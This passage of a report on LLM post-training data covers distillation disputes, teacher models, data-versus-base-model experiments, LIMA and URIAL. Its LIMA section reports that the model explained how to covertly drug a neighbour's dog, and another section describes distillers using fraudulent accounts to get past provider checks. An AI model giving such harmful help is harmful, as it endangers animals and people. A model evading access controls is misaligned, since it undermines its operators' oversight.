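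That is probably a little too strong. To match the sizes of the Magpie datasets, they scored their own examples with a model and kept the best, which in the smaller comparison meant the top 11%, so some of the advantage may come from having more examples to choose from. The evidence for human instructions is still good, but it is a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 points on one base model and one short test.

Changing the answers had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B reached 4.15 when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M's original answers, even after a model had picked the best answer wherever there were several. With new answers from the largest Llama, it reached 6.82. The original answers date from mid-2023 and include some from GPT and Claude models. Old human questions can become much more useful when a newer model answers them, so a collection of real prompts keeps its value longer than a collection of answers.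 WildChat-50M reuses WildChat's prompts in the same way, with answers from dozens of open-weight models.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment in Japanese. They machine-translated the instructions, had the same two teacher models answer in Japanese, and trained five base models on the answers. Four of the five models trained on Gemma's answers scored higher than the assistants their developers had released. All five also scored 1.67 to 2.51 points higher than versions trained on a Japanese dataset that GPT-4 had written in the style of Self-Instruct, though that dataset is only about a ninth of the size.

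Every base model scored higher in Japanese when trained on data from Gemma than on data from Llama, by between 0.59 and 1.35 points, although Gemma's own score on the Japanese test was only 0.32 higher than Llama's. In English, Llama's data had produced better results. So a builder cannot assume that the assistant with the highest scores or the most parameters will produce the best training data in every language.

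Instruction tuning in Japanese improved models' writing, role play and answers to science questions, but it did little for their answers about Japanese history, finance and manners. They did better on those topics only after further pretraining on Japanese text. Translated prompts have a related weakness because they reflect what users of English-language websites wanted to know, whereas Aya's volunteers could write about what people around them ask.

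### Who may train on a closed model's answers

A project that uses a closed model as its teacher depends on the company that runs that model. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless the customer has permission. The article also notes that distillation is not illegal. Terms of use are a contract with the account holder, so it is less clear how they apply to someone who downloads a dataset of outputs published by someone else. Many builders avoid the question. Ma and colleagues, for example, discarded the original answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M partly so that they could release their dataset under a permissive licence.

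For years the companies rarely enforced these terms in public, but in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others were extracting their models' abilities on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic competes with all three and did not publish its logs, but it described its evidence, which included shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

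The volumes are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's alleged total is about a third of the number of answers Ma and colleagues generated for a single academic dataset, so it would be small for ordinary instruction data, but the requests were for scarcer material. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and had it grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model. Distillers also used Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, so a teacher model can evidently supply data for every stage of post-training.

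When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic responded by building software that detects such patterns, tightening its checks on the educational and research accounts that distillers had been exploiting, and sharing information with other companies. It also began working on ways to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

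The US government then took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the administration planned to share information about such attempts with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that any of this would worry Chinese laboratories.

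In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), they also argued that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring the distillation data.

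The agencies' most unusual recommendation was that providers subtly alter their answers, without telling the user, when a request is very likely to be malicious distillation (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). The accused companies may notice, since according to the advisory they have sophisticated methods for detecting such countermeasures, but a small research group probably doesn't. If a provider mistook the group's requests for malicious distillation, the group could unknowingly publish a dataset of degraded answers.

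If press reports are right, these measures have not stopped the practice. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies the models that reportedly benefited as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash that appeared on 17 October, about six weeks after Astra.

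People who know the industry disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. The documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common but not how much it contributes. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. No company has published a comparison of its main models trained from the same base with and without such data, which would be needed to measure what the data adds.

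### Open-weight teachers

A builder who downloads the teacher model avoids most of these problems. Nobody can close the builder's account or secretly alter the model's answers, and the licence is often permissive. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets people train other models on Llama 3.1's outputs if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

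Large companies now train on other models' output too. NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* describes a published set of 30 million synthetic examples and the use of open teacher models licensed for commercial use. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, write that NVIDIA's Nemotron models have long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, observed in July that American developers also build products directly on Chinese open models.

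Open-weight teachers may still depend on closed ones indirectly. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how Chinese open-weight models allegedly draw on unauthorised extraction from American closed models, and how Western developers then lawfully post-train those open weights. American developers cannot lawfully distil the closed models directly. If the allegations are broadly true and providers learn to block distillation, the next generation of open teachers could improve more slowly, and so could the datasets that outsiders make with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote the April memo, similarly argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

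Governments can also restrict the open models used as teachers. In October, the US Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the order extends to models that other companies have trained on DeepSeek's outputs. If it does, a supplier to the government would need to know which model generated each part of its training data, including any public datasets it used.

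## Experiments that vary the data and the base model separately

Companies have not published comparisons that isolate what their private data adds, but small-scale comparisons are easy to run, and academic groups have run many since 2023. Researchers keep the base model fixed and change the post-training data, or do the reverse, and see which changes the score more. Some studies test several base models with each of several datasets, which also shows whether the best data depends on the model. Nearly all of this work covers only instruction tuning.

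### More of ChatGPT's answers, or a larger base model

In the spring of 2023, many people expected open models to catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Vicuna's developers claimed to have reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, which first circulated in May 2023. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of the conversations came from ShareGPT, and the rest from a published set of ChatGPT answers and from chatbots on Discord servers.

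About 70 crowd workers compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the 13-billion-parameter model scored no higher than its base model on any of four tests with known answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (factual questions answerable from Wikipedia), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Adding more ChatGPT output to the training data left the scores flat or lowered them, whereas using a larger base model raised them steadily.

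The crowd workers seem to have responded mostly to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the model trained on 150 million tokens 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83% of the time. In one published example, ChatGPT and the trained model explain a reinforcement-learning method with the same layout and confident tone, but the trained model's explanation is completely wrong.

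Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should improve base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They added that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another group's assistant without paying for expensive annotation. They therefore considered the data much easier to replace than the base model.

One of their own tables complicates this. Besides the broad conversations, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions. These are the scores on that test:

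| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Replacing the broad data with the targeted data added 12 points on either base model, and replacing the smaller base model with the larger one added 5 points with either dataset. So data limited performance more than the base model did on this test. On a news summarisation test, the base model mattered more. The larger model added 2.0 points with broad data and 4.4 with targeted data, while targeted data added only 0.5 points on the smaller model and 2.9 on the larger one.

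Training on data written to resemble a test shows little about general ability, so the table narrows the paper's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The experiment is good evidence that one broad kind of data soon stops helping with knowledge and reasoning, but weak evidence about broad data in general, because the researchers tried only one such mixture. They acknowledge in a footnote that they used size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model. They also note that using ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning might have worked better than copying its answers.

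### Twelve datasets on one base model

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) covers many more kinds of data. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B separately on twelve open instruction datasets, including OpenAssistant, Dolly, Self-Instruct, Alpaca and ShareGPT, and then on mixtures of them. They called the LLaMA models trained on their best mixture Tülu, the first in a series from the Allen Institute for AI.

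None of the twelve datasets was best on every test. Flan V2, which consists mostly of older language-processing exercises with short answers, produced the highest MMLU score of the twelve (50.6) and the lowest AlpacaEval score (3.2%). AlpacaEval is a set of 805 open-ended requests, scored by how often GPT-4 rates the model's answer above that of an older OpenAI model. ShareGPT produced the highest AlpacaEval score (70.5%). A dataset of step-by-step reasoning raised the school mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.0, while six of the other eleven datasets lowered it. The best mixture of datasets produced a higher average score than any single dataset.

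Wang and colleagues also trained several base models on that mixture, so we can compare the range of scores due to the data with the range due to the base model. The table shows AlpacaEval separately from the average of the other five tests, which cover exam questions, mathematics, reasoning, questions in other languages and programming.

| What changed | Average of five tests | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
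| Twelve datasets, all on LLaMA 13B | 24.3 to 39.5 | 3.2 to 70.5 |
| Four base models of about 7B, all on the best mixture | 21.4 to 43.4 | 23.5 to 57.3 |
| LLaMA from 7B to 65B, all on the best mixture | 36.2 to 55.7 | 48.6 to 62.3 |

For open-ended requests, the choice of dataset mattered about twice as much as the choice among the four base models. On the other five tests, the base model mattered more. Untuned LLaMA 13B averages 33.6 on those five, and tuning lowered that average with eight of the twelve datasets.

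The AlpacaEval scores probably overstate the effect of the data. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on ShareGPT scored 62.4%, slightly more than the 65-billion-parameter Tülu (61.8%), and it is hard to believe that the smaller model is more capable overall. Wang and colleagues found that their 13B models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. Answers in ShareGPT average 358 tokens, compared with 31 in Flan V2, so ShareGPT may have done well partly because it teaches a model to write long answers.

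The ranges also depend on which base models and datasets the researchers compared. Two of the four base models, OPT and Pythia, were weak even for 2023. OPT was pretrained on 180 billion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, compared with one trillion for LLaMA 7B and two trillion for LLaMA-2 7B. Without these two, the range due to the base model on the five tests shrinks from 22 points to 7, less than the 15 points due to the dataset. So it makes little sense to say that the base model accounts for a certain share of an assistant's performance without naming the base models and datasets compared.

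Wang and colleagues replied directly to the False Promise study. They agreed that existing datasets could not bring open models close to ChatGPT. But they expected imitation data to achieve a lot more if it covered a wide enough range of skills, because the existing datasets differed so much from each other.

### OpenAssistant's models

The OpenAssistant team also trained several base models on its volunteers' conversations. The table gives Kilcher and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models. "Language tests" is the average score on seven standard tests of reading and common sense. The Elo-type rating uses a language model as the judge, and the last two columns give scores on OpenAI's Evals collection and HumanEval.

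| Base model | Language tests, before | Language tests, after | Elo | Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 60.33 | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-30B | not given | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Falcon-40B (mixture) | 72.29 | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

On the language tests, training changed the score by about two points at most, while the trained models differ from each other by up to 14 points. Pythia's score fell slightly, although Kilcher and colleagues write that their models consistently outperform the corresponding base models. They report a LLaMA base score only for the larger 65B model (67.24), so the 30B model's gain is unknown.

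The team did not train all three models on the same data, so the base model alone does not explain these differences. The Falcon mixture had about 88,000 examples. Only a third were OpenAssistant conversations, and the rest came from sources such as ShareGPT, Dolly and sets of programming and mathematics exercises. The results are still consistent with the base model determining most of the score on the language tests. They also show the same gap between impressions and test scores that Gudibande and colleagues found. The Falcon model trained only on top-ranked conversations had a higher Elo-type rating than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's score on Evals (0.87) was more than three times as high.

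### The same questions with different answers

Instruction-tuning datasets usually differ in both their questions and their answers. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, kept the questions fixed by having more than 50 open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, answer the user messages from WildChat. Each model took part in over a million conversations. Generating the data took about two months and an estimated 10,000 hours of H100 GPU time.

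They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers. The table shows four of the six, and its AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Teacher | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | GPQA (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.86 | 41.0 | 29 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.23 | 24.9 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 21.1 | 30 | 4 |
| Command R+ 104B | 6.05 | 13.4 | 31 | 4 |

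Changing the teacher tripled the AlpacaEval score but made almost no difference on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or on MATH, a set of competition problems. Neither a teacher's size nor its own scores predicted which teacher would be best, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues. The largest teacher produced the lowest AlpacaEval score, and Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B are essentially tied on the AlpacaEval leaderboard.

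Feuer and Hegde think the trained model inherits mainly the teacher's thoroughness, clarity and tone. On 80 MT-Bench turns, Qwen used bold text 741 times, and the model trained on its answers used it 808 times. Llama used it 406 times, and the model trained on its answers used it 331 times. Like Gudibande and colleagues, Feuer and Hegde conclude that the trained model picks up knowledge and mathematics from the teacher only when the data targets them.

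More data of the same kind helped a little. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 conversations raised the AlpacaEval score from 41.0 to 41.7 with Qwen2.5 72B as the teacher and from 24.9 to 27.4 with Llama 3.3 70B. At the smaller size, using Qwen instead of Llama raised the score by about 16 points. The average score across nine tests kept rising with more data for most teachers, but the gains tapered off early for WildChat's original answers, which came mainly from GPT-3.5. The saturation that Gudibande and colleagues saw in 2023 may therefore have been partly due to the quality of the answers available then. Mixing answers from two teachers produced scores between those from each teacher alone.

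Feuer and Hegde used these findings to build a training mixture called Re-Wild. It combines 246,750 WildChat conversations answered by Qwen2.5 72B with 99,800 exam-style questions and 20,000 algebra problems. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average score on nine tests when trained on Re-Wild than when trained on Tülu 3's instruction data, which is about two and a half times as large. The comparison slightly favours Re-Wild, because its exam questions come from the training set of MMLU and one of the nine tests is a harder version of MMLU. But Re-Wild did especially well on chat and instruction following, where those questions are unlikely to help much. The tests did not include programming.

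### A two-by-two comparison from published scores

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, trained two base models on the same three datasets with the same settings, and also tested both models without instruction tuning. Their results let us work through P(B, D) with real numbers. The table covers two of the three datasets, Orca-AgentInstruct and the newer SmolTalk, and gives the average score over 14 tests.

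| Base model | No data | Orca | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 31.13 | 32.42 | 35.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.74 | 47.72 | 51.38 |

Suppose a group starts with SmolLM2 as its base model and Orca as its dataset. Switching only the dataset to SmolTalk gains 35.49 − 32.42 = 3.07 points. Switching only the base model to Llama gains 47.72 − 32.42 = 15.30 points, about five times as much, so the base model is the main bottleneck in this comparison. Making both changes gains 18.96 points, 0.59 more than the two separate gains combined, so the better data helps slightly more on the better model.

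The result is the same for a group that has SmolLM2 and no instruction data. It gains 4.36 points by adding SmolTalk and 10.61 by switching to untuned Llama. An untuned model can produce the larger gain, despite being a poor chat assistant, because of what the tests measure. Twelve of the 14 come from public leaderboards that also rank base models, and much of what they measure is knowledge and reasoning that a base model can show without tuning. They give little credit for the most obvious effect of instruction tuning, which is to make a model usable as an assistant.

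The change of model was also much larger than the change of data. Llama 3.1 8B has almost five times as many parameters as SmolLM2, whereas Orca and SmolTalk are both large, carefully made datasets. With the third dataset, Tülu 3's, the scores were 35.16 and 50.32, within about a point of SmolTalk's. The two programming tests also exaggerate the difference between the models. SmolLM2 went from solving one of HumanEval's 164 problems to three, and a score that low could reflect trouble with the test's format. Without the programming tests, moving from SmolLM2 to Llama while keeping Orca gains about 10 points instead of 15, and switching to the better data gains about 3.

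In this experiment, SmolTalk's training utility is more than twice as high on the stronger model (9.64 points against 4.36). Wang and colleagues found the opposite within the LLaMA family. Their best mixture raised the average of the five tests by 9.5 points on the 7B model but by only 1.6 on the 65B model, which already scored 54.1 before tuning. A strong model may have had little left to learn from the older data. Better base models do not seem to gain consistently more, or less, from data.

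### When the best base model depends on the data

The interaction in the worked example is small, but it can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Feuer and Hegde trained two base models of similar size on answers from the same three teachers. These are the AlpacaEval scores:

| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Qwen2 7B's answers | Qwen2.5 72B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 17.3 | 41.0 |
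| Qwen2 7B | 15.9 | 27.1 | 36.7 |

The Llama base model is ahead by about 5 points when both base models are trained on the small Llama's answers, and the Qwen base model is ahead by about 10 when both are trained on the small Qwen's. Feuer and Hegde infer that a base model learns best from a teacher in its own family. That fits the first two columns, but the Llama base model did far better with answers from Qwen2.5 72B than with answers from any Llama, so a teacher's quality can matter more than its family.

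The MT-Bench results of Ma and colleagues show a similar reversal. When their four base models were all trained on Magpie, OLMo 2 13B scored highest and Qwen 2.5 7B lowest. The reverse was true when the models were trained on human-written instructions with Llama's answers.

The ranking of the base models is more stable on tests of knowledge and mathematics. After training on data from these three teachers, the Llama base model scored between 3% and 6% on MATH, and the Qwen base model scored between 17% and 21%. No choice of teacher came close to closing the gap between the two models, though none of this data was made to teach mathematics.

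### Larger grids

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, which reports mainly on ten base models, each fine-tuned on each of ten datasets. The base models had roughly 7 billion parameters and came from English, Chinese and Japanese projects. Some datasets were good or bad for almost every model. Alpaca and UltraChat usually helped, while FLAN, a relative of Flan V2, lowered most scores. Mathematics datasets raised mathematics scores. But the size of the benefit varied considerably between models, and two datasets that affected one model similarly could have conflicting effects on another.

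Harada and colleagues also mapped 757 of their models, using the probabilities that each model gives to the text of 1,950 test questions. Models with the same base model form tight clusters, while models that share a dataset are scattered. The researchers take this as evidence that the base model has more influence than the data. The evidence is limited because the map measures how similarly two models predict text, not how useful they are. Most of the models were also trained on only 1,000 examples, which can change how a model answers without changing its predictions much. In a smaller comparison, though, models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate.

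The largest comparison is *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its team trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B on more than 120 datasets, in over 600 runs, and evaluated the results on 22 tests. The three base models ranked in the same order after training as before. The choice of dataset made a large difference in mathematics and programming, which many datasets specifically target, but little difference on general tasks.

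A dataset's score in the arena depends on the test conditions as well as on the intrinsic value the team aims to measure. The datasets range from a few thousand examples to more than a hundred thousand, so size and content vary together. Standardised training settings make the comparison fair in one sense but penalise a dataset that would have needed other settings. Given the results of Harada and colleagues, a ranking for three base models may not hold for a fourth.

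Most of these experiments also stop at models of about 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the newest base model in them, Qwen3 8B, dates from 2025. It is hard to know how well their results apply to the far larger models that developers release now. When a base model has already been trained on instruction data, as Olmo 3 has, part of the benefit attributed to the base model comes from that data.

### Public data against the developer's own post-training

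Feuer and Hegde also tested the assistants that Meta and Alibaba had made from the same two base models. The difference between a developer's assistant and an outsider's version shows roughly how much the developer's unpublished post-training contributes. The last column averages seven tests, leaving out MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

| Assistant | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Seven other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
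| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's version | 7.20 | 30.8 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Qwen2.5 72B's answers | 6.86 | 41.0 | 36 |
| Qwen2 7B, Alibaba's version | 7.17 | 33.1 | 44 |
| Qwen2 7B, trained on Qwen2.5 72B's answers | 7.25 | 36.7 | 42 |

Both outsider versions beat the developers' own on AlpacaEval. But on the seven other tests, Meta's version leads by about five points, and it scores twice as high on MATH (12% against 6%). Alibaba's version leads by only two points, or one when the outsider uses answers from Alibaba's own Qwen2 7B assistant.

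The outsiders trained their versions only with instruction tuning on ordinary chat requests, while the developers had also used preference training. The remaining gap therefore reflects the developers' methods as well as their data. The outsiders also relied on the developers' work for their best teacher, a finished assistant they could use only because Alibaba had published its weights.

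## How few examples can turn a base model into an assistant

Most of the datasets in those experiments contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. In May 2023, a group led by researchers at Meta trained an assistant on 1,000 examples. If that is enough, post-training data can hardly be scarce, because a small team could write that many itself.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) based their experiment in *LIMA* on what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean post-training in general. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. They reasoned that if post-training is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model.

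The imitation experiments of Gudibande and colleagues fit the first part of this, since training LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers changed its style without improving its test scores. The corollary also assumes that a model can pick up a format from few examples and that a format is all the base model lacks. But an assistant also has to refuse some requests, keep track of a long conversation and work through problems step by step. If each of these counts as a format, there are many formats, and each may need its own examples. "Sufficiently" is also vague, since a thousand examples could be enough for pleasant answers to everyday questions but far too few for reliable mathematics.

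### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took most of their examples from websites where people had already written good answers.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, short creative writing | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
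| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers describe the last 250 examples as manually written, but they wrote only 200 from scratch. They picked the other 50 from an existing collection and lightly edited some of them.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. The researchers discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. From wikiHow, they used article titles as questions and the article text as answers. Popular Reddit answers are often jokes, so they chose those examples by hand. They wanted varied questions with answers in a similar style, so they kept to one tone in the answers they wrote themselves, usually acknowledging the question before answering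 it.

They then trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data for up to 15 passes. Perplexity on held-out text got worse while the model's answers got better, so they couldn't use it to decide when to stop. Instead, they read the model's answers to 50 held-out prompts and picked a checkpoint by hand.

### LIMA against other assistants

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other assistants on 300 prompts. For each pair, they chose the better answer or said neither was significantly better. The forum post *MetaAI*, subtitled "less is less for alignment", criticises how Zhou and colleagues presented the results. The table uses the percentages in the post's calculations, and the last column excludes ties.

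| Other assistant | LIMA better | Neither | Other better | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 67 |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44 | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 | 25 | 42 | 44 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24 | 22 | 54 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18 | 25 | 57 | 24 |

The abstract of the LIMA paper reports that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure is correct, but more than half of those cases are ties. The post estimates that LIMA would have won 29% of its comparisons with GPT-4 if the judges had been unable to declare a tie. Either way, LIMA clearly lost to the two best assistants of the time, and the claim that it competes with the state of the art is too generous.

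The post also criticises Zhou and colleagues for running no standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming. Commenters replied that post-training rarely improves such scores, and that human judgements may be more trustworthy than tests whose questions could have leaked into the training data. These are fair points about tests in general, but the omission still matters because the hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from. Gudibande and colleagues found in the same month that crowd workers' preferences are weak evidence of ability.

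The post is right that the evidence on safety is thin. The training data included 13 harmful or toxic requests with full or partial refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without anyone noticing, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. No other assistant was tested on the same 30 prompts, so it is hard to say whether 80% is good. The post also argues that fine-tuning on good examples can never rule out harmful behaviour, since a deceptive character could have written the same examples. One commenter objected that the hypothesis does not imply such a guarantee, which seems right.

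The test prompts also suited LIMA. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but they admit that the groups had significant contact. Of 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example with a related format. They rated half of LIMA's answers to the 50 prompts as excellent and six as failures. LIMA coped reasonably well with unfamiliar requests, failing on four of 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data.

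The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most useful for judging how much data an assistant needs, because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same base model as LIMA on 52 times as many examples. However, an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's training answers, and most of them are short, whereas LIMA's average about 685 tokens. Later researchers found that picking a dataset's longest answers rivals careful selection. The result shows that a small good dataset can beat a large mediocre one, which is consistent with the view that good data is scarce.

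### When more examples helped

Zhou and colleagues ran further experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples because training was less stable with 1,000. Training on Stack Exchange data without their quality and style filters lowered the score by about half a point. The model also gave better answers when trained on Stack Exchange's varied questions than on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. But using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no measurable difference.

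Those extra examples were all of one kind, but adding examples of a new kind had a large effect. The original LIMA was trained on no conversations longer than one exchange, and 15 of its 42 answers failed in ten test conversations. The researchers added 30 longer dialogues, ten of which they wrote themselves, and retrained the model. One of 46 answers then failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%.

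Thirty examples are very few, which supports the corollary. But the model could not hold a conversation well after training on the original thousand, so the number of examples an assistant needs probably depends on how many different things it has to do.

### Replacing training with a prompt

If post-training mostly selects a format, it might be possible to do without it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much an assistant differs from its base model:

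1. Give the assistant a question and record its answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position in the answer, give the base model the question and the assistant's answer up to that point.
3. Find where the assistant's next token ranks among the base model's predictions.
4. Call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

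Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. The shifted tokens were often words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals. Facts, such as a dog breed's name and weight in one example, mostly appeared at unshifted positions. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues take this as direct evidence for the hypothesis.

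The measurement overstates how similar the models are in use, because the base model always continues text that the assistant has written. Once the assistant has begun a refusal or chosen a way to solve a problem, the base model only has to continue it. The remaining 7.8% of tokens would be about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, and a single one can determine whether the model answers or refuses.

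Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training the model. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a good assistant and three example exchanges before the user's question. Each example answer responds to the request, gives details, often as a numbered list, and ends with a summary. In one example, the user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests better options. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

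In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench to test the method on more base models. The table compares each base model with the assistant its developer made from it. Lin and colleagues' scores run from 1 to 5, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Lin: URIAL | Lin: developer's assistant | MT-Bench: URIAL | MT-Bench: developer's assistant |
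|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | not tested | not tested | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | not tested | not tested | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | not tested | 6.50 | 8.99 |

On Lin and colleagues' own test, the URIAL prompt outperformed the developer's post-training for two of the three base models. On MT-Bench, it came close to post-training for the same two models but fell far behind for newer or stronger ones. Much of the difference arises in the second turn of each conversation, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 with the prompt and the post-trained GPT-4 scored 9.03. URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below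 the 7.73 scored by Meta's assistant version.

Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with the prompt. Post-training made models much less sensitive to such settings, which makes an assistant easier to run reliably.

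The content of the examples did matter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn when Zhao and colleagues prompted it with six good examples, but only 2.13 after they moved each answer to a different question. They also compared prompting with instruction tuning on the same examples, using between three and 4,000. With good data, the two were almost equal on the first turn, but tuning was clearly better on the second.

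Prompting with three examples, which almost anyone can write, therefore replaces much of instruction tuning for single questions. It is not a substitute for developers' current post-training. Lin and colleagues wrote that training may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

### Style saturates before reasoning does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the corollary on tasks with checkable answers. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly following a power law:

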